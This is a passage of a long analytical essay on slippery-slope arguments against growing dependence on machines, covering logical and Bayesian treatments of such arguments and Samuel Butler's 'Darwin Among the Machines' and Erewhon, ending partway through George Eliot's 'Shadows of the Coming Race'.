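# Slippery-slope arguments against gradual dependence on machines

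## What the argument claims and when a slippery slope is a good reason

A slippery-slope argument is an argument against taking a first step because it will probably lead, through further steps, to a bad outcome. People who make this kind of argument about machines think that a society cannot safely stop halfway. In their view, a society adopts one useful device after another, and each adoption makes the next more likely and going back harder, until people lose control of the things they depend on. Samuel Butler published a version in 1863, and writers on the risks of artificial intelligence still debate later versions.

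A hypothetical driver installs a navigation app and at first uses it only in unfamiliar cities. It also warns of traffic jams, so she soon uses it on the way to work. After a few years she has thrown out her road atlas and couldn't describe the route to her sister's house. Her employer, knowing that every driver has the app, hands out addresses without directions. The council stops replacing road signs. She did nothing foolish, but although she could have given up the app with almost no trouble in the first month, she might now lose her job if she did.

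The driver has become dependent on the app, in the sense that she can no longer do without it except at serious cost. What it would cost at a given moment to give up a machine already in use is its exit cost. Stated for a whole society, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each step towards heavier machine use is attractive to the people who face it.
2. Each step raises the exit cost.
3. Each step makes the next step likelier.
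4. No stopping point is stable, where a stopping point is a level of machine use at which people could halt and stay.
5. The end of the sequence is bad, and bad enough to outweigh what the steps brought in.
6. So people should stop early, or never start.

The conclusion is in tension with the fourth premise. If no stopping point is stable, stopping early wouldn't help, and the only solution would be never to start. The sensible reading is that stopping points get harder to hold as dependence grows and becomes harder to reverse. The driver's story makes the first three premises look plausible but gives little support to the other two. A driver may well spend decades letting the app suggest routes while doing the driving herself, and being lost without a phone is no catastrophe. Anyone who wants to extend the argument from one driver to a civilisation has to defend those two premises.

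### Conceptual, causal and political slopes

In *What's Wrong with Slippery Slope Arguments?*, Govier (1982) found that the logic textbooks of the day disagreed about what the supposed error was. Some treated the slope as a problem about vague concepts, some as a problem about precedent, and others as a claim about causes. She separated four types of argument known as slippery slopes and held that two of them need not contain a logical error. For arguments about dependence on machines, the useful division is between conceptual, causal and political slopes, with precedent falling mostly under the political.

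A slope is conceptual when nobody can draw a sharp line between the acceptable and the unacceptable. The ancient example is the heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet enough removals leave a single grain. Similarly, a program that lists three routes is plainly an aid and one that steers the car has taken over, but a designer could get from the first to the second through changes too small to object to. On its own, this is a poor reason to refuse the list of routes. Inferring "there is no difference" from "there is a continuum" is an old fallacy, which *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (Walton, 2015) traces in textbooks back to 1930 under the name "argument of the beard". Vagueness also gives nobody an incentive to take the next step. The Incidental Economist, a policy blog, gives an example in a discussion of the legal scholar Frederick Schauer.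 The American federal government's taxing power would in theory let it tax incomes at 100 per cent, but it has no incentive to do so, so there is no slope. In the argument about machines, the first premise is supposed to supply the incentive at every step.

On a causal slope, one step brings about the next. In his 1992 book on slippery-slope arguments, Walton described the basic form, in which a first action would plausibly cause a second, the second a third, and so on to an outcome nobody should bring about, so nobody should take the first action. By 2015 he thought that this left out what makes the slope slippery. His revised scheme adds a grey zone in the middle of the sequence. The person loses the ability to stop somewhere inside it, and she can't tell in advance where.

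Walton's example is a father warning his daughter not to try heroin. Pleasure drives the early steps toward addiction, and the misery of withdrawal drives the later ones, once the body has adjusted. Walton calls these forces drivers. In the argument about machines, convenience drives the early steps and the difficulty of giving up the machine drives the later ones. But the analogy makes this argument look stronger than it is. Walton grants that people vary in how easily they become addicted, but the father can point to a known pattern of tolerance and withdrawal. The difficulty of giving up a machine differs from one machine to another, so someone has to establish it in each case.

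In a political slope, one decision changes what the same people, or others, will accept next. Schauer supplied terms for these slopes in 1985. According to Mayo in *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, Schauer called the step under discussion the "instant case" and the feared later step the "danger case". He counted something as a slope argument only if the person making it conceded that the instant case was unobjectionable in itself. Someone who opposes navigation apps because drivers stare at screens is therefore not making a slope argument. Mayo adds that there must be intermediate cases, since otherwise the danger is a cliff rather than a slope, and that the arguer must expect future decision-makers to choose worse than people would today.

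That last condition applies closely to machines, because deskilling, the loss of a human ability through disuse after a machine takes over the task, would leave the later deciders worse at judging the machine. Mayo gives an example that is also relevant to delegation, the handing of a task or decision to a machine. A mother is tempted to let her child pick a candy bar at the checkout to keep him quiet, but hesitates because he may come to think he has a say in the shopping. Delegating to software can also change expectations, though only those of the people around it. An employer who has once let a program set the delivery routes may find that nobody remembers who used to set them.

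On Mayo's definition, the feared outcome has to be a decision. "Don't drive drunk, you might crash" is not a slippery-slope argument, because a crash isn't a decision. Read strictly, this definition would exclude the half of the driver's story in which a skill faded without anyone choosing it. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) offers a broader definition that helps a little. It covers any case in which a decision you might like materially raises the probability that others will make a decision you oppose, by whatever route. The fading skill then counts as one of the routes.

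### How a first step changes the next decision

Volokh, also a legal scholar, wanted to replace the slippery-slope metaphor with a list of mechanisms. His running example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. Several of his mechanisms also apply to dependence on machines, though the machine examples below are not his.

Registration makes confiscation cheaper, because the police then know which houses to search. Similarly, a firm that has digitised its records for one program can add a second for much less. Registration may also change attitudes. Volokh argues in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a later serialisation of the article, that people tend to assume an existing rule has a sound justification and then accept other proposals that rest on it. A patient who knows that software already reads the X-rays at her hospital may infer that somebody has checked whether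 it should. People can also overlook a large overall change when each step is too small to be worth a busy person's time.

Another of his mechanisms works through political power. If gun registration is a nuisance, fewer people buy guns, so fewer voters would resist confiscation. Similarly, drivers who still read road signs have a reason to support keeping them, and that group shrinks as more drivers switch to the app.

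A slippery slope can occur even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose nine doctors in a clinic vote on software that writes letters to patients. Three cautious doctors most want the software to draft letters and a doctor to check them. Their second choice is no software, and their last is software that sends letters unchecked. Three enthusiasts most want the software to work alone, with checking as their second choice and no software as their last. Three sceptics most want no software, but they would rather let it work alone than spend all day correcting its drafts.

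The cautious doctors and the enthusiasts vote to adopt drafting with checks, and the proposal passes six to three. A year later, a proposal to drop the checks also passes six to three, because the sceptics now side with the enthusiasts. Yet if the clinic had voted at the start between no software and unchecked software, it would have chosen no software by six to three. The cautious doctors have ended up with unchecked software, the outcome they like least. They could have prevented this by voting against the first proposal, even though drafting with checks was their first choice.

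Volokh calls preferences like the sceptics', which favour both ends over the middle, "multi-peaked". He finds slippage unlikely when voters are fully rational, have unlimited time and always like an option less the further it lies from their favourite. *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) applies his idea to British identity cards, where some voters who would rather have no cards would still prefer compulsory ones to a vague and costly semi-compulsory scheme. Volokh notes in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* that a middle position can also fail because it is a burden to run. This is probably the best available support for the premise that no stopping point is stable, but it depends on people disliking the halfway arrangement for its own sake, and many halfway arrangements are pleasant.

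### How likely the end has to be

None of these mechanisms means that a slide *will* happen. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, say that one step only makes the next more likely, and perhaps still not very likely. The strength of a slope argument is therefore a matter of degree, and the psychologists Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have proposed a way to measure it. They use Bayesian decision theory, in which a person weighs each possible outcome by its probability and by how good or bad it would be. On this account, a slope argument is stronger when the bad outcome is more probable after the first step, and when that outcome would be worse.

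They also looked for why slopes might really be slippery, and tested one explanation on sixty psychology students at Cardiff University in their 2006 paper. The students read that Finland forbids building on land with an unusually high number of large animal species. Areas with 114 and 149 species had failed to qualify for protection, while areas with 224 and 259 had qualified. Thirty of the students then had to say whether an area with 179 species should qualify. Before they answered, half of them learned that an area with 194 species had qualified, and the other half that one with 218 had. Of the 15 students told about the area with 194 species, 11 said the area with 179 should qualify, compared with none of the 15 told about the area with 218.

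The other thirty students didn't classify any areas. They rated the argument that the newest area shouldn't get protection because the area with 179 species would then get it too. The average rating was 4 when the newest area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. So students found the slope argument more convincing in the same case where one nearby precedent shifted the boundary of the category. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, report the same link between similarity and perceived strength across further experiments, and conclude that many slope arguments may have an objective basis in how people classify things. The groups were small, the land was fictional and nobody had anything to gain from the slide, so the results are evidence that the mechanism exists but little evidence of how far a society would slide.

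It is less clear whether people multiply probability by badness. In one experiment in Corner (2008), *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, 76 students rated arguments from 0 to 10. Average ratings were higher when the outcome was likely than when it was unlikely (5.8 against 4.4), and higher when it was very bad than when it was milder (5.8 against 4.5). But multiplication implies that likelihood should matter more when the outcome is worse. Only one of four such experiments showed a significant interaction between the two factors, and in that one likelihood mattered more when the outcome was mild.

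Multiplying the chances is still useful as a standard for what people ought to conclude. Suppose, for illustration, that ten steps lie between the present and the bad end, and that each has a 0.9 chance of following the one before it, regardless of anything else. The chance of reaching the end is then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. Suppose also that stopping now would rule out the bad end but forgo benefits worth 20, and that the bad end would do harm of 100.

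| Chance of each step | Chance of reaching the end | Expected loss from going on | Is stopping worth 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 90 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 35 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 11 | No |

Stopping becomes the better choice when the probability of each step is above about 0.85. Nobody can estimate the chance of a future social change precisely enough to tell 0.8 from 0.9, which should worry both sides. Assuming a worse outcome doesn't settle the matter either. If the harm at the end is 1,000, stopping is better even at 0.8 per step, but with a large enough harm the same calculation would rule out nearly any first step. Volokh points out that setting up a police force carries some risk of a police state, and that people accept the risk because they have to.

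The table assumes that the steps are independent, which seems wrong for machines. Competition between firms, for instance, might make every step more likely. Suppose this pressure is either strong, making each step 0.99 likely, or weak, making each 0.81 likely, and that the two cases are equally probable. The average chance per step is still 0.9, but the chance of completing all ten is the average of 0.90 and 0.12, or about 0.51 instead of 0.35. Each completed step is also evidence that the pressure is strong. After five steps, the chance of completing the other five is 0.79, compared with 0.59 if the steps were independent.

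A common cause can also weaken the case for refusing. If competition would bring about the end with probability 0.40 even if one town or country refused the first step, then refusing lowers the risk only from 0.51 to 0.40. Refusing saves an expected 11 but gives up 20. The relevant figure is how much the first step *raises* the probability of the end, as in Volokh's definition. That increase can be close to zero even when the probability of the end given the first step is high.

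### Why people call it a fallacy

Textbooks usually list the slippery slope as a fallacy, and the way people use it gives them some reason to. Walton's example comes from February 2015, when Britain allowed the creation of babies with genetic material from three people to prevent mitochondrial disease. Opponents called it the first step towards designer babies. *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure doesn't automatically mean approving others, and Walton, who defends slope arguments in general, thinks the reply was basically right. The opponents had named the first and last steps but none of the steps between them.

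LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, complains that such arguments sway people even when the details are vague or missing, and that any insight in a good one can usually be put better another way. In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001), the philosopher David Enoch goes further and makes a slope argument against using slope arguments. He argues that because people are bad at telling good ones from bad, those who allow the good ones will end up allowing the bad ones too. Corner's experiments count against the premise, since his students did distinguish likely slides from unlikely ones. But whether people accept a slope argument also depends on how they think. PsyPost's *Conservatives are more prone to slippery slope thinking* describes research in which people who relied more on gut feeling were also readier to accept slope arguments.

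A slippery-slope argument is not fallacious if the arguer names a mechanism for each step, claims only that the first step makes the final outcome more likely, and shows that the added risk outweighs the benefits lost by stopping. The objection that the first step does not automatically lead to that outcome is a good answer to someone who says the outcome is certain, but it does not answer this argument.

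Walton imagines a better reply from the person being warned, who says she will stop before it gets dangerous. He answers that she can't know beforehand where the danger begins. Volokh answers that she may not be the one who decides. Even if someone could draw a line between the first step and the last, other people may not draw it there later. For the driver with her app, the reply works as long as the atlas is still in the car. It works less well once her employer and the council have made their own decisions without asking her.

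Volokh also points out that people who heed such warnings too readily may refuse a worthwhile step for fear of what comes after, even when most of them agree that the step itself is worthwhile. His remedy is to make the later steps harder. For example, a firm constitutional right to own guns lets gun owners accept minor regulation with less anxiety. By the same reasoning, a council with a legal duty to maintain its road signs could welcome navigation apps with much less to fear.

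## Samuel Butler's case against the machines, 1863 to 1872

Samuel Butler, a clergyman's son who did not want to enter the Church, sailed for New Zealand in 1859 to farm sheep. He read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* there soon after it came out, and began writing about it for *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch. In a letter to the paper in June 1863, he applied Darwin's theory to machines and concluded that people should destroy them all. He reworked the idea several times over the next nine years, and it became three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel whose narrator finds a hidden country that has got rid of most of its machinery.

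People had objected to machines before Butler, mostly for other reasons. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke stocking frames and looms between 1811 and 1816, were fighting over wages and the hiring of untrained labour. In "Signs of the Times" (1829), the essayist Thomas Carlyle complained that mechanical habits had spread from the workshop into religion, politics and thought. His complaint is closer to Butler's, but he didn't describe a series of steps ending in a loss of control. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, quotes Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator is awestruck by machines making machines in Manchester. A religious periodical called *The Primitive Expounder* may have come closest to Butler's argument. In a quotation that circulates online, dated 1847 and usually attributed to R. Thornton, its editor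 warns that a crank-driven calculator would harm schoolchildren by sparing them mental effort. He adds that better machines might one day fix their own defects and have ideas beyond human understanding. If the quotation is genuine, Thornton anticipated the beginning and end of Butler's argument but didn't describe the steps between them.

### The letter of 1863

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius", Butler begins by observing that machinery had changed far faster than any plant or animal, from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*. He argues that this happened because people keep the machines that serve them and drop the rest, so human choice acts on machines as natural selection acts on living things. One feature people choose is self-regulation, which Butler expects to do for machines what intellect has done for humans. He predicts that,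 given enough time, people will be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

Butler doesn't present human subjection to machines as cruel. He says people generally treat their animals kindly, and machines would have reason to be kind too, since they would need people to build, feed and repair them. But he observes that more men spend their working lives tending machines every day, and he thinks subjection is only a matter of time. The letter then abruptly calls for war to the death against every machine. To readers who say this is impossible, Butler replies that the impossibility "at once proves that the mischief is already done", and that the servitude has begun.

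Butler treats being unable to give up machines as an admission of servitude. He adds that people are "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage", so being unwilling to give them up also counts, as a sign of how deep the servitude goes. People could escape the charge only by smashing every machine, which nobody was going to do. If they would keep their machines whether or not they were in servitude, the fact that they keep them doesn't help decide which is true.

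Butler's inference is weaker still because he demanded the destruction of every machine. In *Erewhon*, a character says that people stripped of all their machines, even knives and clothing, would soon die out. If that is right, the demand was as impossible for a Stone Age hunter to meet as for a Victorian, so its impossibility can't show that anything had recently gone wrong.

The letter itself also contains a counterexample. While arguing that people and machines need each other, Butler remarks that if all the animals in Great Britain died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful. So the British couldn't give up their livestock, yet throughout the letter livestock are his model of a subject race, with people as the masters. How hard it is to give something up therefore doesn't settle which side is in charge.

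A testable claim would have to be narrower. Someone could pick one machine, estimate how hard it would be to give up at two dates, and see whether the difficulty had increased. Who decides how people use the machine is a separate question. The steam engine of 1863 would probably have confirmed Butler's fear that machines become harder to give up. It would have been a poor example of machines taking control, because the owners of the mills and railways were making the decisions.

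### The professor's treatise

Butler returned to England in 1864. In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he recalls rewriting and enlarging the letter twice, first as "The Mechanical Creation", which appeared in the London paper *The Reasoner* on 1 July 1865, and then for the novel. The final version is presented as a treatise by an Erewhonian professor, which the narrator, Higgs, translates and abridges. The treatise had persuaded the country to turn against its machines about five hundred years before Higgs arrives.

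*The Book of the Machines* opens with an argument about consciousness. Nobody who saw the early earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have expected conscious creatures to develop there, yet they did. The professor concludes that machines may become more conscious in the future, even though they show little consciousness now. He then questions the distinction between conscious and mechanical behaviour, asking, "Who can draw any line?" A certain plant closes its petals on flies but ignores raindrops, and a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window. If the plant eats mechanically, perhaps a man eating mutton does too.

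This is a conceptual slope, and it has the usual weakness, since a blurred boundary between a potato and a person doesn't mean that steam engines are progressing from one to the other. In *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, Atmore (2014) reads the clever potato as a deliberate reduction to absurdity of the habit of inferring conscious intention from behaviour that happens to serve a purpose.

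The professor says he fears no existing machine, only the speed at which machines are becoming something else. He admits that the advanced machines he wants to destroy are harmless in themselves. His argument therefore meets Schauer's condition for a true slippery-slope argument, that the first step be unobjectionable.

The next chapter, *The Machines*, turns to dependence. An imagined opponent says that machines must always remain servants because people discard any that fail to serve them. The professor answers that the servant becomes the master "by imperceptible approaches". As evidence, he says that if all machines vanished at once, the human race would be extinct in six weeks. This thought experiment is extreme, because he counts levers and clothing as machines and also takes away all knowledge of mechanics and all machine-made food. It shows that people need tools, but not that they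 need the latest ones. The professor himself draws the modest conclusion that total destruction is out of the question, but that people should destroy as many machines as they can do without.

His argument from competition is much stronger. He says machines "serve that they may rule", rewarding whoever improves them and punishing whoever neglects them. The language is figurative, and the argument doesn't require machines to want anything. If a mill owner keeps his old looms while his neighbour buys better ones, his cloth costs more to make than his neighbour's and he loses his customers. The professor describes such a man as "left behind in the race of competition", and adds that he may die of it. This also answers the opponent. People do discard machines that serve them badly, but competition makes them buy better replacements, so being free to give up a particular loom doesn't make them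 free to do without looms.

The closing chapter of *The Machines* gives a smaller example, an engine driver who can stop his train whenever he pleases. In practice he chooses to stop only where other people have told him to or where something blocks the line, because he depends on his employers for food and warmth and would lose them otherwise. The professor uses the example to argue that people are no freer than engines. Even without his determinism, it shows that a person who is able to stop a machine can still have every incentive not to.

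But the driver's incentives come from a railway company. The professor sees the difficulty, since he asks whether there is "no spontaneity on the part of those who drive the driver". Higgs then says that an obscure argument followed, which he thought it best to omit. The omission may be the best joke in the treatise, but it leaves out what a reader most needs to know, which is whether the people who set the timetable could set a different one.

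### Steam, custom and comfort

The most persuasive passage in the closing chapter is about population. The professor says that steam has allowed people to increase their numbers, so suddenly withdrawing it would leave them worse off than before they had it. It would be as though the population had doubled with no increase in food, and the result would be anarchy.

Suppose, for example, that a country can feed ten million people by hand labour and twenty million with steam. When the engines arrive, it has ten million people, and giving up steam would be inconvenient. Two generations later it has twenty million, and giving up steam would leave half of them without food. Steam has become harder to give up because the population has grown to depend on it, even if nobody has lost a skill and the engines haven't changed. This is lock-in, the process by which an early choice becomes hard to reverse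 because other things are built around it.

The professor concludes that people must choose between much suffering now and being gradually superseded. He leaves out a third course, in which a country gives up its engines over several generations while its population falls. This might avoid a famine, since his warning is about *sudden* withdrawal. He could reasonably have replied that competition rules this out, because the country would have to keep to its plan for a century while its neighbours went on using steam. But the population argument would then depend on the competition argument.

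The treatise gives two reasons why people would let machines supersede them, custom and comfort, and attributes both to people who welcome this. They say the change will be too gradual ever to shock anyone's sense of what he is due. They also say most people will accept any arrangement that gives them "better food and clothing at a cheaper rate". They expect people to live like well-kept animals under kind masters, but not for at least ten thousand years. They ask why anyone should refuse advantages merely because somebody else gains more.

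The professor has no real answer to them. He says that he has nothing in common with people who argue like this. He is as horrified to think that his descendants might be surpassed as he is to think that his remotest ancestors were not human, and he says he would lose all self-respect if he believed that about his ancestors. Many of Butler's readers in 1872 did believe it about their own ancestors and had kept their self-respect. The professor's whole argument depends on the premise that the outcome would be bad, and he supports that premise with a feeling that Butler's readers had reason to laugh at.

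A better answer would have been that the contented party promises good treatment only while man remains "in any way profitable to the machines". Butler's letter of 1863 similarly says that machines depend entirely on people *until* they can reproduce without them. The promised kindness depends on the machines' need for human labour, and neither text gives any reason to expect it to continue if that need ended.

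### Why the treatise stops partway

The letter had demanded the destruction of every machine. The professor asks for an immediate end to mechanical progress and the destruction of all improvements made in the last three hundred years. He would have preferred five hundred but sees the need for compromise, and he insists that "less than this will be insufficient". The Erewhonians reduced the period to 271 years after arguing for several years over whether to spare a kind of mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, which was popular with washerwomen. They finally ruled it dangerous, and it was just recent enough to fall within the limit. In England in 1872, the same rule would have destroyed everything invented since 1601, including the steam engine but not the printing press.

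A man who asks "who can draw any line?" can still consistently set a cutoff year, because his question was about consciousness. A legislature can set an exact cutoff even when there is no sharp difference between the cases on either side, as it does with the age of majority.

He admits that existing machines are harmless and that he fears only their rate of change, so a ban on new inventions should be enough, without destroying anything. If he thinks such a ban wouldn't hold, he has to explain why it would hold any better after technology was returned to its state three centuries earlier, since people had already advanced from that state to the present one.

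Butler has a possible explanation for why an earlier stopping point would be easier to hold than a later one. People who depend on steam power will press for more of it, as will engine builders, coal merchants and rival manufacturers, while people who work with spades face fewer such pressures. This is the milder form of the premise that no stopping point is stable, and his concession is consistent with it. But he would still have to show that three hundred years is enough and that one hundred isn't, and he offers no evidence for either.

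Butler's story shows more clearly than the treatise what it would take to enforce a limit on machines. In *The Colleges of Unreason*, Higgs hears that the destruction of the machines brought deep misery and then a long civil war, which reportedly cut the population in half. The professor's remark about steam would also lead one to expect a loss of half, though in the novel the cause is the war. The anti-machinists won and wiped out all opposition. They wrecked the more complicated machines and the engineers' workshops, and burned every treatise on mechanics. Some appliances survived only because the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion at the national university refused to let the victors carry their principles to their "legitimate conclusions", which would have led to the six weeks of starvation.

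The same professors insisted that the anti-machinists use every known improvement in weaponry while the war lasted, and both old and newly invented weapons were used. The party that wanted to abolish machines had to adopt better ones to win, much as the treatise's account of competition would predict.

The Erewhonians kept to this limit afterwards. By the time of Higgs's visit, new inventions had been a crime for five centuries. For the last two centuries, scholars had collected broken machines as English antiquaries collect flint arrowheads, and no sane person would have considered using one. The novel's own history is therefore evidence against the premise that no stopping point is stable. It is weak evidence, because Butler made it up and because Erewhon was cut off by mountains and had no steam-powered neighbour to keep up with.

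That protection fails at the end of the book. Higgs escapes by balloon, goes home to England, and proposes to ship the Erewhonians to the sugar plantations of Queensland as indentured labourers. As Atmore points out, the scheme depends on steamships, telegraphs and rifles. A country's laws can end the race among its own manufacturers, but they don't bind foreigners.

Gillott (2011), in *Death by Mangle*, uses novels and magazines of the period to show that taking in laundry to mangle was one way a poor household could stay out of the workhouse. He reads the ban on mangles as a serious comment on the Poor Law of 1834, which forced paupers into workhouses, and also as a sign that Butler shared a eugenic vision. The eugenic reading rests on a good deal of inference, some of it from characters in Dickens. The point about laundry is useful whatever Butler intended. When a country gives up a machine,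 some people lose far more than others, and the washerwomen would have lost more from this compromise than the professor who argued for it.

### Machines as limbs

Higgs reports only one writer who seriously tried to answer the treatise. This writer argues that machines are extra limbs, and that man is a "machinate mammal", an animal that keeps some of its limbs outside its body. On this view, a spade lengthens the forearm, an umbrella is an organ for wet weather, a pocket-book holds a man's memory, and a train is a giant's foot that five hundred people can own at once. If this is right, machines are not a rival race that people need to fear.

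Butler had already tried this reply in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken night-thoughts"), published in *The Press* on 29 July 1865 and collected in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). He pretended to have written it under the influence of late-night whisky. In it, he says that an earlier correspondent of the paper, meaning himself, was wrong to "animalise" the machines and predict their triumph. He argues that people became what they are by using tools. Carrying a stick taught their ancestors to walk upright, and having hands to hold things made the mind grow. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Butler wrote this article before "The Mechanical Creation", although it appeared four weeks later. So he seems to have answered the argument first and then returned to expand it.

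The limbs reply does almost nothing to rebut the premise that each step makes machines harder to give up, since a limb is about as hard to give up as anything one can imagine. Butler says in the 1865 article that a race with no tools at all would be "not men at all". He also gives a new reason to doubt that people can stop halfway. Because they keep adding limbs, man is a "shifting basis" on which no settled balance of habit and civilisation can rest. Yet he claims that Chinese civilisation had become as fixed as that of the ants because it had stopped inventing. The remark reflects a prejudice of his time, but it also shows that he thought a society could stop and that he didn't admire the result.

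The reply disputes the premise that the end is bad. If machines are limbs, growing dependence on them is simply growth. This is more convincing for some machines than for others. A spade moves when the digger moves it, but the professor was worried about engines with a governor, a device that adjusts the engine's speed without the driver. A machine that runs itself is less like a hand. A defender of the limbs view could answer that the heart also runs itself, and nobody regards it as a rival.

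A heart has only one owner, but most of the limbs in Butler's reply can be bought or hired. He jokes that only millionaires have the full set. A rich man can attach a special train to himself, while a poor man has only his legs for transport, and the reply classifies people by horsepower. The five hundred passengers who supposedly own a train as their giant's foot don't decide where it goes, because the railway company does. Similarly, the driver's navigation app is a fair substitute for a memory of roads, but a firm she has never dealt with can change it overnight. So the reply may answer the fear that machines will become our masters, but it leaves open the possibility that the people who control them will.

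The reply's author fears that machines will make people so nearly equal in strength that the weak will survive and pass on their weakness, until the body becomes "purely rudimentary" and a man is nothing but soul and mechanism. The part about heredity belongs with the eugenic ideas that Gillott describes. The remaining worry is about disuse, which is close to deskilling. Butler illustrates disuse in both the letter and the novel with the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. It was once a broad foot that kept the hot pipe off the table, and it shrank when smokers stopped resting their pipes on it. The two Erewhonian writers therefore agree that people come to depend on machines and that unused powers fade, but they disagree about whether anything important is lost.

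Atmore thinks the limbs reply exposes a confusion in all the professor's arguments, because they assume that humanity and machinery were originally separate. That seems right about the arguments from consciousness and reproduction, but it doesn't answer the one about population. A country that has grown to twenty million by relying on steam will starve without it, whether we regard the engine as a rival or as a limb.

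### How seriously Butler meant it

Butler denied that he had meant the argument seriously. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the idea that machines would supplant the human race an "obviously absurd theory". He said he had first worked it out "for mere fun" and had put it into *Erewhon* to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His intended target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Joseph Butler, later a bishop, defended Christianity by comparing it with the course of nature. Samuel Butler had kept quiet about this partly because *Erewhon* was already heretical enough, and partly because an explanation would have spoiled the joke. On 30 May he told Darwin that a new preface would make clear that he had "intended no villainy by the machines". In that preface, dated 9 June 1872, he regretted that reviewers had taken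 the chapters for an attack on Darwin, and said they were an example of the "specious misuse of analogy".

Butler made these statements because he admired Darwin and wanted to correct reviewers who had said he was mocking Darwin. They are good evidence that Darwin wasn't the target, but weaker evidence that the machines didn't interest Butler, since by then he had written about them four times in nine years. In his 1901 preface, he says that viewing machines as limbs led him to the theory of heredity in his book *Life and Habit* (1877), according to which living things inherit a kind of memory from their ancestors. He believed that theory to be "quite sound", but he makes no such claim for the professor's side.

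The revised edition of 1901 also has two chapters, placed straight after the treatise, in which a similar style of argument ends in farce. Butler almost certainly wrote them for that edition. In the preface he says that he added about sixty pages, that the printers had used the same plates since 1872, and that Chapter 27 outlines the theory he published in 1877. The preface to his sequel, *Erewhon Revisited Twenty Years Later*, also fits this, because it refers to what appears to be the chapter about Higgs's escape as Chapter 24, and that chapter is Chapter 28 in the revised edition.

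In *The Views of an Erewhonian Prophet Concerning the Rights of Animals*, a prophet reasons that killing and eating people is wrong, that animals are fellow-creatures too, and that killing and eating them must therefore also be wrong. He allows eggs and milk, but his disciples forbid fresh eggs, because each is a potential chicken, and milk, because it belongs to the calf. Citizens get around the rule against killing animals by claiming that many sheep have committed suicide.

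Centuries later, in *The Views of an Erewhonian Prophet Concerning the Rights of Vegetables*, a professor of botany proves that plants and animals are cousins. He concludes that people may eat only what has died naturally, such as windfalls about to rot and cabbage leaves that have turned yellow. Faced with this diet, the country consults an oracle and makes meat legal again. Many Erewhonians believe that the professor secretly ate meat and had intended this result.

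The botanist looks a lot like Butler as he described himself to Darwin, a man deliberately defending an absurdity. Higgs also remarks in the chapter on animals that the Erewhonians "cut their throats in the matter of machinery". Even so, the joke doesn't refute the case against machines. Only logic pushes an egg-eater towards yellow cabbage leaves, and the Erewhonians found that they could refuse to follow it. A manufacturer with a better-equipped rival can't refuse machines in the same way, and neither can a country with too many people to feed. The botanist's premises also include the theory of inherited memory, which Butler called sound. A character's ridiculous conclusion in *Erewhon* therefore doesn't show that Butler rejected the reasoning behind it.

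Scholars disagree about whether Butler meant the argument seriously. Atmore calls the novel an exercise in irony, leaves open how seriously Butler wanted readers to take it, and treats the machine chapters as a study of how analogies mislead. One of his examples is the theologian William Paley, who inferred a divine designer from the likeness between animal bodies and machines. *Babbage Meets Darwin* takes the professor's words to represent Butler's own thinking, because the chapters grew out of Butler's earlier essays. That reading is hard to reconcile with the letter of 11 May, and harder still with "Lucubratio Ebria", an earlier essay in which Butler took the opposite side. *darwin among the machines*, a page on Joost Rekveld's website, reports that the historian Lewis Mumford thought only the call to destroy all machines should be treated with some skepticism.

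Mumford was probably too generous, but he was right to divide the text. Butler said he was showing what a misuse of analogy could do, which suggests separating the claims that depend on analogy from those that don't. The first group includes the professor's claims about machines with stomachs and offspring and most of what he says about consciousness, and a reader who rejects the analogy can drop them. His claims about population, competition and cheap clothing are about how people behave, and they could be true even if Butler wrote them for fun.

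## Novelists and computer pioneers take up the argument, 1879 to 1965

Butler had attributed the loss of control mainly to competition and to a population that only steam could feed. Over the next ninety years, other writers reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Some thought people would decay from disuse or forget how their machines worked, and others thought the machines would act too fast for anyone to stop them. They also disagreed about what the bad outcome would be, something Butler's professor had hardly tried to explain.

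### George Eliot and decay from disuse

George Eliot's *Shadows Of The Coming Race* (1879), a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*, presents the argument as a quarrel between the narrator, Theophrastus, and his friend Trost. Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Trost's name is German for "consolation." When the sight of people doing filthy work upsets Theophrastus, Trost assures him that machinery will soon do it all. Theophrastus finds this less comforting the further Trost extends it, because some people may not be fit for anything higher than the work they would lose.

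He has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold sovereigns one by one and sorts the good from the bad. The machine was real, and according to Small it had been in regular use since 1866. He has also heard of a machine for drawing the right conclusion, and he supposes that an improved model will find true premises. He asks whether steel organisms will one day replace the human race.

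Trost replies that machines are extensions of the human body, like limbs. He adds that "when we cease, they cease," because each new machine takes new human skill to build it, supply it with material and read its results.

The narrator answers that Trost has also said that better machines will need less tending. If so, they may come to supply, repair and reproduce themselves, and then they won't need people at all. This is his strongest reply, because Trost's reassurance depends on machines needing people, and Trost himself expects that need to shrink. But a need can shrink for a long time without disappearing, just as a factory that has gone from fifty mechanics to one still can't run without that last mechanic.

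Trost loses his temper and says he meant that people will remain the "nervous centre" of all this machinery, and that subtler machines will produce subtler thinking. If pressing a brass button could clear London's refuse, he argues, many brains would be free for higher things, with enough to occupy them for generations.

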